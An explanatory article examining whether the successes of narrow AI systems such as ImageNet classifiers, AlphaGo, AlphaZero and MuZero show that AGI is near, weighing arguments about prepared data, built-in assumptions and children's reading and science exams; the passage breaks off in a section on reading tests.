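# Does the success of narrow, dataset-trained AI show that artificial general intelligence is near?

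## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

A narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) system performs one task, or a small fixed set of tasks, and cannot take on others unless people rebuild or retrain it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though authors set different thresholds. From about 2012, narrow systems improved quickly at recognising objects in photographs, transcribing speech and playing games. In March 2016, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. Engelking recalls in *Smart Robots are Still Far From Reach* that news stories soon treated the match as a sign that superintelligence was coming.

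Many AI researchers argued that the successes of narrow AI were no sign that AGI was near. They said that each system depended on data people had prepared and assumptions people had supplied, and that none could do things an ordinary schoolchild does, such as read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it. Versions of this argument appeared in interviews, lectures and papers throughout the late 2010s, and their conclusions differ.

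### Learning from examples

Most of the successes came from machine learning, in which an algorithm learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, explained the procedure in a lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), using the example of a program that sorts pictures into categories. People choose the categories, such as cats, dogs and flying animals. They collect pictures, represent each one as a list of numbers and attach the correct label. The algorithm starts only after this, when it builds a statistical model from the labelled lists, a step Etzioni called "the last mile of learning". The model then assigns new pictures to the categories.

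A curated dataset is a collection of examples that people have selected, cleaned or labelled so that a system can learn a task from it. According to Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, the classifier that set off the boom, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, learned from roughly a million images in about a thousand categories. It used a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. The algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections until a given picture tends to produce the right label. This method is called "deep learning" when the network has many layers.

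Before any learning began, the designers of the 2012 classifier also wired the network using a scheme called convolution, which treats a circle in the top left of a picture as the same thing as a circle in the bottom right. The network therefore did not have to learn from examples that objects keep their identity when they move. Anything designers fix in advance like this is a built-in assumption, also called a "prior" or "inductive bias" in the technical literature.

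Users want such a system to generalise, that is, to perform well on cases that differ from those in its training data. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, showed how this can fail in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to output the same number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. Marcus argued that the far larger networks of 2018 still had this weakness and did well on cases similar to their training examples but broke down on less similar ones.

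AlphaGo, a narrow system that plays the board game Go, also relied on both kinds of human contribution. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) summarises how it learned from games played by human professionals and from games against itself, and how it combined its networks with a search through possible moves. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, but DeepMind, the London company that built it, still gave it the rules, the structure of the board and the search procedure. Marcus (2018) made this objection in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* to DeepMind's description of the system as starting from a blank slate.

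### The premises and the step to AGI

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Narrow systems succeed because people prepared the data from which they learn.
2. They succeed because people also supplied the right assumptions for each task.
3. They fail broad tests that children pass, such as reading a story and answering questions about it.
4. Therefore their success does not show that AGI is near.

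*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reports that the achievements of deep learning had led some to propose that AGI must be close and would need only larger models and more data. The paper also gives the standard reply, that these systems often fail when a task changes slightly and still depend on the experience and prior knowledge that people gave them.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the fullest explanation of why preparation by people matters even when the machine wins. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other skills. Observers are therefore right to infer general intelligence from a person's skill at the game. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this inference fails for machines, because designers with unlimited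 data, or unlimited freedom to build in assumptions, can produce as much skill at a task as they like. The score is then little evidence of how well the system would learn anything else. In Chollet's view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

Chollet also answered a familiar complaint about sceptics. The historian of AI Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer mastered something, many critics said it was not real thinking. Chollet replied that the critics had a point, because the intelligence in a chess program belongs largely to the researchers who wrote it, and onlookers confuse the researchers' work with the program it produced.

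His principle implies that if enough data can produce skill at Go, it could also produce a passing score on a children's reading exam. Passing such an exam would therefore not by itself establish that a system is general, although failing it counts against the system's generality. The people who proposed these exams as a test did not always draw this conclusion.

### Three conclusions that people run together

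The fourth line of the argument is open to three readings, and the same author sometimes moves between them.

- **No evidence.** Success at a narrow task is just as likely whether AGI is near or far, so a forecaster should ignore it.
- **Weak evidence.** Such success makes near AGI somewhat more probable, but only somewhat.
- **Far off.** AGI is decades away, or more.

The premises about data and assumptions bear only on the first two. They remove a reason to think that AGI is near, but they don't give a reason to think it is distant, just as finding that a thermometer is broken is no reason to believe the room is cold. The premise about children's tests goes further because it identifies things that machines could not do. But getting a date from it also requires an estimate of how long those things will take to achieve, which the premise doesn't provide.

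Etzioni's writing contains both the first reading and the third. In January 2017 he called for a "more measured approach" that recognises that superhuman success at Go does not translate into human-level performance on a broad range of tasks (quoted in Webb (2017), *What AI needs is a dose of realism*). In February 2020 he argued in *MIT Technology Review* that victories at Go, poker or the video game Quake were not even an early warning of human-level AI, because humans did most of the intelligent work by framing the problem and designing the solution. He credited AlphaGo's win to the team at DeepMind. In the same article he wrote that machines were decades away from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old, a much stronger claim that does not follow from his remark about AlphaGo.

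A rejoinder on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, took the middle position. Its author agreed with much of what Etzioni wrote about games, but concluded that rapid progress in them "is evidence, but not nearly conclusive evidence" that AGI is coming soon. Marcus, a sceptic, takes a similar position in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he calls success on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, "a limited indicator" of general intelligence. He therefore still treats such success as some evidence, which puts the two sides closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

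### The child who can read

Comparisons with children are common throughout the literature, and Etzioni used them especially often. In an October 2016 interview, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he combined the premise about data with a test of reading. He said that AlphaGo had learned the right moves by processing 30 million positions, while a student preparing for a school exam cannot look through 30 million earlier papers marked "successful" or "not successful" and learns instead from advice, conversation and books. He added that no program could pick up a book, read a chapter and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can. His institute had offered a prize for software that could take an eighth-grade science test, and no team had scored above 60 percent.

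In the same interview he defended his view that human-level AI was at least 25 years away. He based this number on a survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, rather than on AlphaGo or reading tests. He had asked them when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense. None expected it within ten years, 67 percent answered "the next 25 years and beyond", and a quarter said never. His forecast was therefore only as reliable as the experts' ability to predict such things.

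In the 2017 lecture, Etzioni made the point about breadth humorously by imagining a conversation with AlphaGo at a party. He asked whether it could play poker, cross the street or at least tell him something about Go, and each time the answer was no. He told Engelking that his six-year-old was smarter than AlphaGo, and that machine learning is "99 percent human learning".

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, developed the reading test further in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*. They used a passage from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's novel *Farmer Boy*, in which a boy asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a wallet and Mr. Thompson slaps his hand to his pocket. A reader can easily say why he did that and whether he knew the wallet was gone before the boy spoke, but only by knowing that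 people carry wallets in their pockets, can drop things without noticing, and hurry to check when they suspect they have lost something valuable. Wilder states none of this. Marcus and Davis wrote that no AI yet built could reliably handle such questions.

Sceptics often name a particular school grade, as in the version that uses a third-grade reading exam. That version is best treated as one form of a common argument, since many people have proposed school tests for machines. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) traces such proposals back to at least 2003 and describes a Japanese project to pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam. The project reportedly ended in 2016, partly because its builders could not make a machine that understood meaning broadly enough.

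Davis, a sceptic who distrusted ordinary exams as a test of AI, warned in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) that what is difficult for people is often easy for machines, and the reverse. A program might manipulate the equations of general relativity without knowing how the everyday world works. Exam writers leave out facts that every human candidate already knows, such as that the contents of a test tube spill if it is turned upside down. Davis therefore judged that a program could pass standardised tests with very little of this knowledge.

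### Davis's forecast and its grounds

In August 2019, Davis told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that he would be surprised to see AI match people "across the board" before about 2069 (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, 2019). That standard is close to the definition of AGI given above. The interview was part of a project on people who were relatively optimistic about the dangers of AI (Long, *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, 2019).

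Davis named three gaps: researchers did not know how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, they did not know how to represent the meaning of language or of what a computer sees, and they lacked a good theory of learning. His long forecast also depended on two judgements. He thought the field was heading in the wrong direction, towards systems that learn a whole task from data, and that the problems would take decades to solve even after it changed course. Someone could accept all three gaps and still reject the 50-year forecast by holding that the existing direction would close them.

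Unusually for this debate, he also described what would count against his view. He said that startling progress on understanding would change his timeline. When his interviewer asked for examples, he named three results that would impress him: a system that answered every question in a set designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, a program that read basic narrative text and answered questions about it, or one that did the same for a film.

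In the interview, Davis also put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. That figure partly reflects his belief that people can build advanced machines safely and switch them off, so it is a poor guide to when such machines will arrive.

### Arguments from the methods and from comparable cases

Marcus's position in 2018 was narrower than Davis's. He listed ten concerns about deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty with inferences that go beyond what a text states. He gave no date for AGI, but concluded that the field must supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach it. His main reason was the failure to generalise outside the training data, which his even-number experiment had shown two decades earlier.

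In August 2019, AI Impacts gathered arguments of this type in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* and sorted them into two groups. It used "current methods" to mean already known techniques, with no qualitatively new ideas. Its standard for human-level AI was high-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

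"Inside view" arguments look at how the methods work. Two of them concern ingredients: intelligence may need innate knowledge that nobody can feasibly build in, and training to human level may need more data than anyone can collect. The others name capacities that the methods may be unable to produce:

- models of cause and effect
- the combination of known parts into new wholes
- abstract rules
- hierarchical structure, as in the grammar of a sentence
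- the transfer of lessons from one task to another
- common sense

"Outside view" arguments are based on comparable cases rather than the details of the case at hand. Some tasks that researchers specified decades ago, such as skilled manipulation with a robot arm, remained unsolved. Earlier generations had wrongly predicted that the methods of their own time would lead to human-level AI. Other hard problems have also taken a very long time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that 99 years passed between Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves and their detection, and he expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years.

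The inside-view part of the list relies heavily on Marcus, who wrote or co-wrote a work cited for each of its eight arguments, so the list has a narrower base than it appears to. The compilers deliberately left out arguments that only weaken the case for optimism, such as the complaint that people had overstated recent progress. Much of what Etzioni said about AlphaGo is of this kind. The remaining arguments support the claim that known methods will not suffice, but they imply that AGI is far off only if new methods are slow to come.

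Some people who built the narrow systems shared this caution. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, said in December 2018 that there was "much further to go" to AGI and that board games are in some ways quite easy because the rules for moving between positions are so well specified (reported in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*).

### Claims about the systems of their day

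All these writers were describing the systems of their time, and the careful ones said so. Marcus, for example, put the words "thus far" in nine of the ten headings that list his concerns. By 2020 the description already fit less well. The LessWrong reply to Etzioni pointed to GPT-2, a program that had learned from a vast quantity of internet text with relatively little "spoon-feeding" by its makers. In *AGI versus broad shallow intelligence*, Marcus has since written that the old division between narrow and general AI "no longer feels complete". He adds that he and Davis wrote their book in 2018, just before large language models, the successors of GPT-2, became widespread. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) still classes most of today's large models as narrow, but under a new definition. It judges the textbook definition, intelligence confined to a single task or domain, inadequate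 for them.

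## What did narrow systems owe to prepared data and built-in assumptions?

Researchers can check parts of Etzioni's quip that machine learning is "99 percent human learning." They can count the labour behind a dataset, rebuild the dataset to see whether scores hold up, or remove human knowledge from a game program to see whether it plays worse. Several groups ran such checks on systems from 2012 to 2019, and their results give uneven support to the premises about data and built-in assumptions.

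### How a classifier learns from labelled pictures

An image classifier of the 2012 type starts with connections of random strength. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. A program turns a photograph into numbers, three for each dot of the image (its red, green and blue). A picture 224 dots wide and 224 high gives 150,528 numbers.
2. The network multiplies and adds these numbers layer by layer until it produces 1,000 outputs, one for each category. A final step scales them into probabilities that sum to 1.
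3. The program looks up the label that people attached and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on that label. If the label is "whippet" and the network gave whippets a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3. At 0.9 it would be about 0.1.
4. A calculation called backpropagation works out, for each connection, whether strengthening it slightly would raise or lower the error. The program then nudges every connection in the direction that lowers it.

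The cycle runs through the whole collection many times. The researchers then freeze the connections and count the correct answers on photographs they held back. Nobody has to describe what a whippet looks like. This was the great advance over older systems, whose designers wrote the visual features themselves. But only the label separates a right answer from a wrong one in the cycle, so the results depend heavily on the people who supply the labels.

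In this case the labels came from ImageNet, an image collection meant to cover most English nouns. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy. For each category they queried several image search engines, sometimes adding a word from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"). They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more varied images.

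Then they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a set of pictures with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained the object. A picture entered the collection only if enough workers agreed, and a hard category such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat".

By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The yearly competition used a subset of 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds, and another 150,000 images for checking and testing. A similar earlier benchmark had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images, few enough for a small team to label. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the labelling of ImageNet "ghost work", a term for the large and mostly hidden human labour behind automated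 systems.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found only five wrong labels. But the workers who labelled the images had an easy task. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), they only confirmed or rejected a suggested label without seeing alternatives, so an image could pass even if another category described it better.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

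A score on held-back pictures is useful only if it carries over to other pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by recreating the test set. They collected new photographs from a similar period on the photo-sharing site Flickr, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task, and assembled 10,000 test images. They then ran both the old and new sets through classifiers from about a decade of research.

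Every classifier did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83 to 72 percent, and the 2012 network from 56.5 to 44 percent. Across all of them, the new accuracy followed the old one closely along a straight line (both in percent):

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope of 1.11 rules out the explanation that researchers had spent years fitting their classifiers to the quirks of the old test. If they had, the latest classifiers would have lost the most accuracy and the slope would be below 1. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, so progress on ImageNet reflected real improvement at recognising pictures of this sort.

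Recht and colleagues suspected that the way people had picked the pictures was the cause. They knew what share of workers had accepted each candidate picture as an example of its category, so they built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool, each with a different average share. With an average of 73 percent, close to that of the original test, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. At 85 percent it fell by 3.2 points, and at 93 percent it rose by 2.1. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks that followed the 2012 one. In a small check on another dataset, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for classifiers as on the old images.

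*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later reported that the new test was harder than its makers intended, because a handful of votes gives only a noisy estimate of how easy a picture is. After correction for this noise, only about 3.6 points of the average drop remained unexplained. The classifiers therefore generalised to equivalent pictures better than they first seemed to. But the correction also confirms that the score depended heavily on how people selected the pictures, since a slight difference in how researchers used the workers' votes changed accuracy by as much as several years of research had.

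### Shortcuts, and some altered video games

A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that lets a system answer test questions correctly without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Shortcuts are hard to spot because the score looks the same whether or not the system has that ability.

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle follows a fixed rule, moving down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe how programs trained to play Pong came to depend on this guide. The programs had learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting towards those that earned more points. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced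 their moves highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player.

The dependence shows only when someone breaks the link between the opponent's movements and the ball's. Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the trained player. The ball moved as before, and the change would not put a human player at a disadvantage, but the trained players got worse because they had been inferring the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

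An earlier and much-cited experiment used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, who worked at the company Vicarious, trained a widely used reinforcement learner called A3C on the standard layout. They then tested it on altered layouts without further training. They compared it with a system of their own, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and plans backwards from the reward it is to reach. These were the average scores:

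| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.33 on the standard layout, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. A3C had learned which movements worked in one screen layout, and these were of little use in another.

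The table makes the Schema Network look somewhat better than it should. It received a list of objects and their attributes from a separate vision system instead of working from the picture. Much of its flexibility therefore came from a large built-in assumption that a scene consists of objects which affect their neighbours. In one set of trials A3C received the same information, which helped it with the raised paddle and the three balls but made little difference otherwise.

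Kansky and colleagues also gave no A3C score for the standard layout or for random play, so readers cannot tell exactly how far A3C's score fell. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* cites the experiment as evidence that such players drop to chance level, but these scores do not establish that. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames of the game, which is very few for this method.

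Blüml and colleagues answered the objection about training. Their AI players had each practised on 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, and most used algorithms from 2015 to 2018. The changes to the games were mostly simplifications, such as stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. More than 120 people also took part, after practising the original game for 10 to 15 minutes.

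The human players improved on 13 of the 15 altered games, on 11 by a wide margin. IMPALA, the most robust of the trained systems that worked from the picture alone, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. But it was so strong originally that, over a larger set of altered games, it still averaged higher scores than expert humans. A big drop in score shows that a system learned something other than the general skill, but the system may still play better than most people.

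### Why every learner needs assumptions

People cope with a raised paddle because they already know a lot about objects, walls and bouncing balls. They too bring assumptions to the game, as any learner must for mathematical reasons.

In 1996 David Wolpert proved the main result, known as "no free lunch", which is that no learning method beats any other on cases it has not seen, when results are averaged over all conceivable worlds. Suppose a learner knows whether each of three mushrooms is poisonous and has to predict a fourth. Both "poisonous" and "safe" are consistent with what it has seen. If every possible assignment of those labels to the four mushrooms is equally likely, the three known cases provide no information about the fourth, and every method of prediction is right half the time. The same is true if the learner knows a million cases instead of three.

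Learning works in practice because the actual world is much more regular than the average conceivable one. A learner benefits from this regularity only if it favours some explanations over others before it sees any data, for instance by assuming that mushrooms that look alike are probably alike in other ways. In Marcus's even-number experiment, no training example showed what to do with a 1 in the last place, so a person who correctly answers 15 is relying on a prior belief that the rule is the same for every digit.

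Narrow systems therefore did rely on built-in assumptions, but so would any learner, including a fully general one. This reliance counts against a system only to the extent that the assumptions are specific to its task. Convolution, which treats a shape the same way wherever it appears, is useful for nearly any photograph, whereas a rule for evaluating pawns is useful only for chess. A natural test is to remove the task-specific assumptions one at a time and measure how much skill the system loses. DeepMind did roughly this between 2016 and 2019.

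### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo chose its moves by looking ahead. From the current position it explored many imagined continuations, and at each point it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result so far of the continuations that began with that move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and P is the probability that a neural network assigned to it beforehand. The search tries moves with a high P first. As N grows, the bonus u shrinks, and the choice of move depends more on the search results and less on the network's initial estimate.

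Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. It predicted the expert's next move correctly 57 percent of the time. Its inputs included features that programmers had written, such as whether a move starts a successful "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the whole board. With only the raw board and move history as inputs, its accuracy was 55.7 percent.

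DeepMind also improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. But the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues supposed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training by self-play concentrates on a single best one.

But human games were not enough to train AlphaGo's second network, which estimated who was winning. It at first memorised the results of those games, with an error of 0.19 on positions from its training data and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, which brought both errors to about 0.23. In October 2015 AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

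**AlphaGo Zero** used no human games or hand-written features. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and gave it only the positions of the stones as input. Its single network learned to predict the winner of each game and the moves that its own search would select. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so each round of training improved the network that guided the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm with human data and features.

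AlphaGo Zero did not need Go players' knowledge, but it still depended on its engineers' choices. Besides the rules, the board and the search, they built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. Without any search, its network rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. Using a newer type of layer in the network added over 600 points, and merging the two earlier networks into one added about 600 more.

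**AlphaZero** did not use the rotations and reflections, because they do not apply to chess, where pawns move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except one that depended on the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In 100-game matches, it won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 against the shogi program Elmo.

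Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that was still built into the program. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. Its inputs and outputs matched the board and encoded special cases such as castling and promotion, so each chess move was one of 4,672 numbered possibilities. The researchers also had to set a maximum length for games of chess and shogi.

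DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, using 44 million games of self-play for chess alone. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the learning method was general across three games, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

Unlike its predecessors, MuZero planned without using the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways the earlier systems had used the rules during search: to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search relied instead on a network that learned to predict the reward, the likely winner and the promising next moves. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same algorithm set a record across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous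 best method on 42 of them.

MuZero still relied partly on programmed rules. It learned by playing real games, and the program that ran those games applied the rules, returned the results and supplied the legal moves at the start of each search. MuZero also kept the search procedure, the convolutional network and a board encoding much like AlphaZero's. DeepMind set the amount of search at 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The main version of MuZero needed 20 billion frames for each Atari game, equal to over ten years of continuous play, though a second version achieved strong results with a hundredth of that.

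### Marcus against Sutton

In 2018, before MuZero existed, Marcus objected to DeepMind's talk of a blank slate. People had programmed the Go systems' tree search and chosen a convolutional network that suited the board, so he took these systems as evidence for building structure into AI. He proposed that AI would need more innate machinery, including ways to represent objects, causes, places, paths, and individuals that persist through time.

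Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and pleases the researchers, he wrote, but in the long run general methods that use growing computing power overtake these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

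Marcus and Sutton could agree on every fact about AlphaZero. Marcus counted its tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counted it as one of his two general methods. Neither thought that a program should contain a library of Go openings. They disagree about knowledge that is broader than Go openings but narrower than a general method like search, such as the idea that the world is made of lasting objects, which Marcus would have designers build in and Sutton would leave the system to discover.

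DeepMind's series supports Sutton on knowledge of particular games, since the programs played as well or better each time the designers removed some of it. The series has little bearing on knowledge of objects and causes, which a program can ignore when its whole world is a board of 361 points. The altered video games are more relevant, and the evidence from them is mixed. Objects supplied by designers made the Schema Network far more adaptable than A3C. Blüml and colleagues found that players given a list of objects did almost as well when colours changed, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed. One such player, which also expressed its strategy as a decision tree, lost only about 20 percent of its score overall. But IMPALA, which had no built-in notion of objects, stayed above expert level on average. Blüml and colleagues concluded that human assumptions were the better approach.

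### Chollet's measure of intelligence

If a system can reach the same skill with either more data or more built-in assumptions, a fair comparison has to account for both. Chollet's 2019 definition does this by treating intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* explains that, under this definition, the more intelligent of two equally proficient agents is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage.

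In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

"Priors" is how much of the solution the designers put in at the start. "Experience" is the relevant information the system takes in during training. "Generalisation difficulty" is how far the test goes beyond the training. The full version of the formula also weights tasks by importance and rewards higher skill. It measures each quantity by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a certain job, a length that nobody can calculate in general. The formula is therefore a guide to what to count, and Chollet offered a set of puzzles called ARC for practical testing.

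In an example with invented numbers, two programs learn a new board game, and each wins 80 percent of its games against the same club player. All amounts of information are in the same arbitrary unit.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 80% | 80% |
| Priors | 50 | 10 |
| Experience | 350 | 40 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 20 | 20 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 20 ÷ 400 = 0.05 | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 |

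The two programs would tie on a benchmark, but Program B is eight times as efficient. If A turned out to have practised on near copies of most of the test positions, its generalisation difficulty might drop from 20 to 4 and its result to 0.01, though it would still win 80 percent of its games. If A's designers instead replaced 40 units of human knowledge with 400 more units of practice, the result would be 20 ÷ 760, or about 0.03. This version would rely less on built-in knowledge, but it would be less intelligent by this measure.

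AlphaGo Zero did better than that hypothetical program. It had fewer priors than AlphaGo, and its three-day version also played fewer games, 4.9 million compared with the 30 million behind AlphaGo's second network, although each game took far more computation, which Chollet's formula does not count. It was still very inefficient compared with people. A professional who played five games a day for fifty years would complete about 91,000, less than a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's total. That gap is large, even though the comparison leaves out everything else a person has learned or inherited.

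### How far the two premises held

For image classifiers, the premise about data was almost exactly correct. People chose the categories, gathered the pictures and approved each one, and how they chose affected the scores. For Go, the premise was correct in 2016 but out of date the following year. Etzioni contrasted AlphaGo's 30 million positions with a student's few past papers, but DeepMind was about to remove the need for those positions.

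Instead of prepared examples, AlphaGo Zero and its successors needed a setting where a program could play millions of games quickly and get the result of each without a person supplying it. Go, chess and Atari games meet this condition, but conversation and most paid work did not in 2019. So a weaker form of the premise still holds, that the machines excelled where people could supply either labelled examples or a fast simulator with a score.

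Every system relied on built-in assumptions, as the no-free-lunch result implies it must, but the task-specific part of those assumptions shrank quickly. By 2019 one algorithm, MuZero, could learn Go, chess, shogi and dozens of video games with few adjustments. DeepMind still trained a new network from random connections for each game, and the trained networks were as narrow as before. Task-specific knowledge can't be the main reason they were narrow, because MuZero began with almost none about any particular Atari game, and each network could still play only the game it was trained on. A simpler explanation is that each network was trained on only one task, and none of these experiments tested a single network trained on a great many tasks.

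## What have school reading and science tests shown about machines?

The claim that machines fail tests children pass was the easiest part of the argument to check, because school exams are marked and there are records of how children did. From 2014, Etzioni's institute worked on Aristo, a program for answering school science questions, and other groups built programs that answer questions about a text. Such programs were still failing in 2016. By 2019 the best could pass parts of the exams, and researchers were arguing about how much passing proves.

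### Why researchers chose school exams

The best-known test of machine intelligence, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, is whether a program can pass for a person in conversation. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) listed three faults: the test did not specify who asks the questions, programs that merely retrieve stored sentences had fooled some judges, and a pass-or-fail result does not measure progress.

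In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) argued that school exams should be part of any better measure of machine intelligence. Exams produce a score, get harder from grade to grade and let anyone compare a program with children. The program had to take the exams exactly as written, so that nobody could rephrase a question to suit a computer.

Some questions in New York State's fourth-grade science exam, for children of nine or ten, need only a single fact, such as which part of a plant produces seeds. Others need several. In one, students choose gravel, sand, blacktop or grass as the best surface for a roller-skate race. A program that relies on which words often occur together will go wrong, because "grass" often appears with "race" and "sand" with "surface". Answering reliably requires knowing that skates roll best on something smooth and that blacktop is smooth.

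Clark and Etzioni used such examples to answer Davis's objection that exams leave out what every child already knows. They agreed that no exam would include one of his sample questions, whether you can fold a watermelon to fit it into a bag. But they thought many exam questions draw on this kind of knowledge indirectly. In one, a student feels some smooth objects inside a bag without looking, and the candidate has to say which property she can most likely identify. To choose the correct answer, shape, the candidate has to know that hands can detect shape but only eyes can detect colour.

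They wrote that a machine that passed would "not necessarily" be intelligent, though it would show several skills that people associate with intelligence. They also wrote that if existing methods were enough to pass, given more data and computing power, this would itself be "a startling result".

### What a reading exam measures in a child

In a reading exam, a child reads an unfamiliar passage and answers questions about it. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. As pupils get older, the passages get longer and the questions move from facts stated in the text to interpretation and reflection (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025, *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*).

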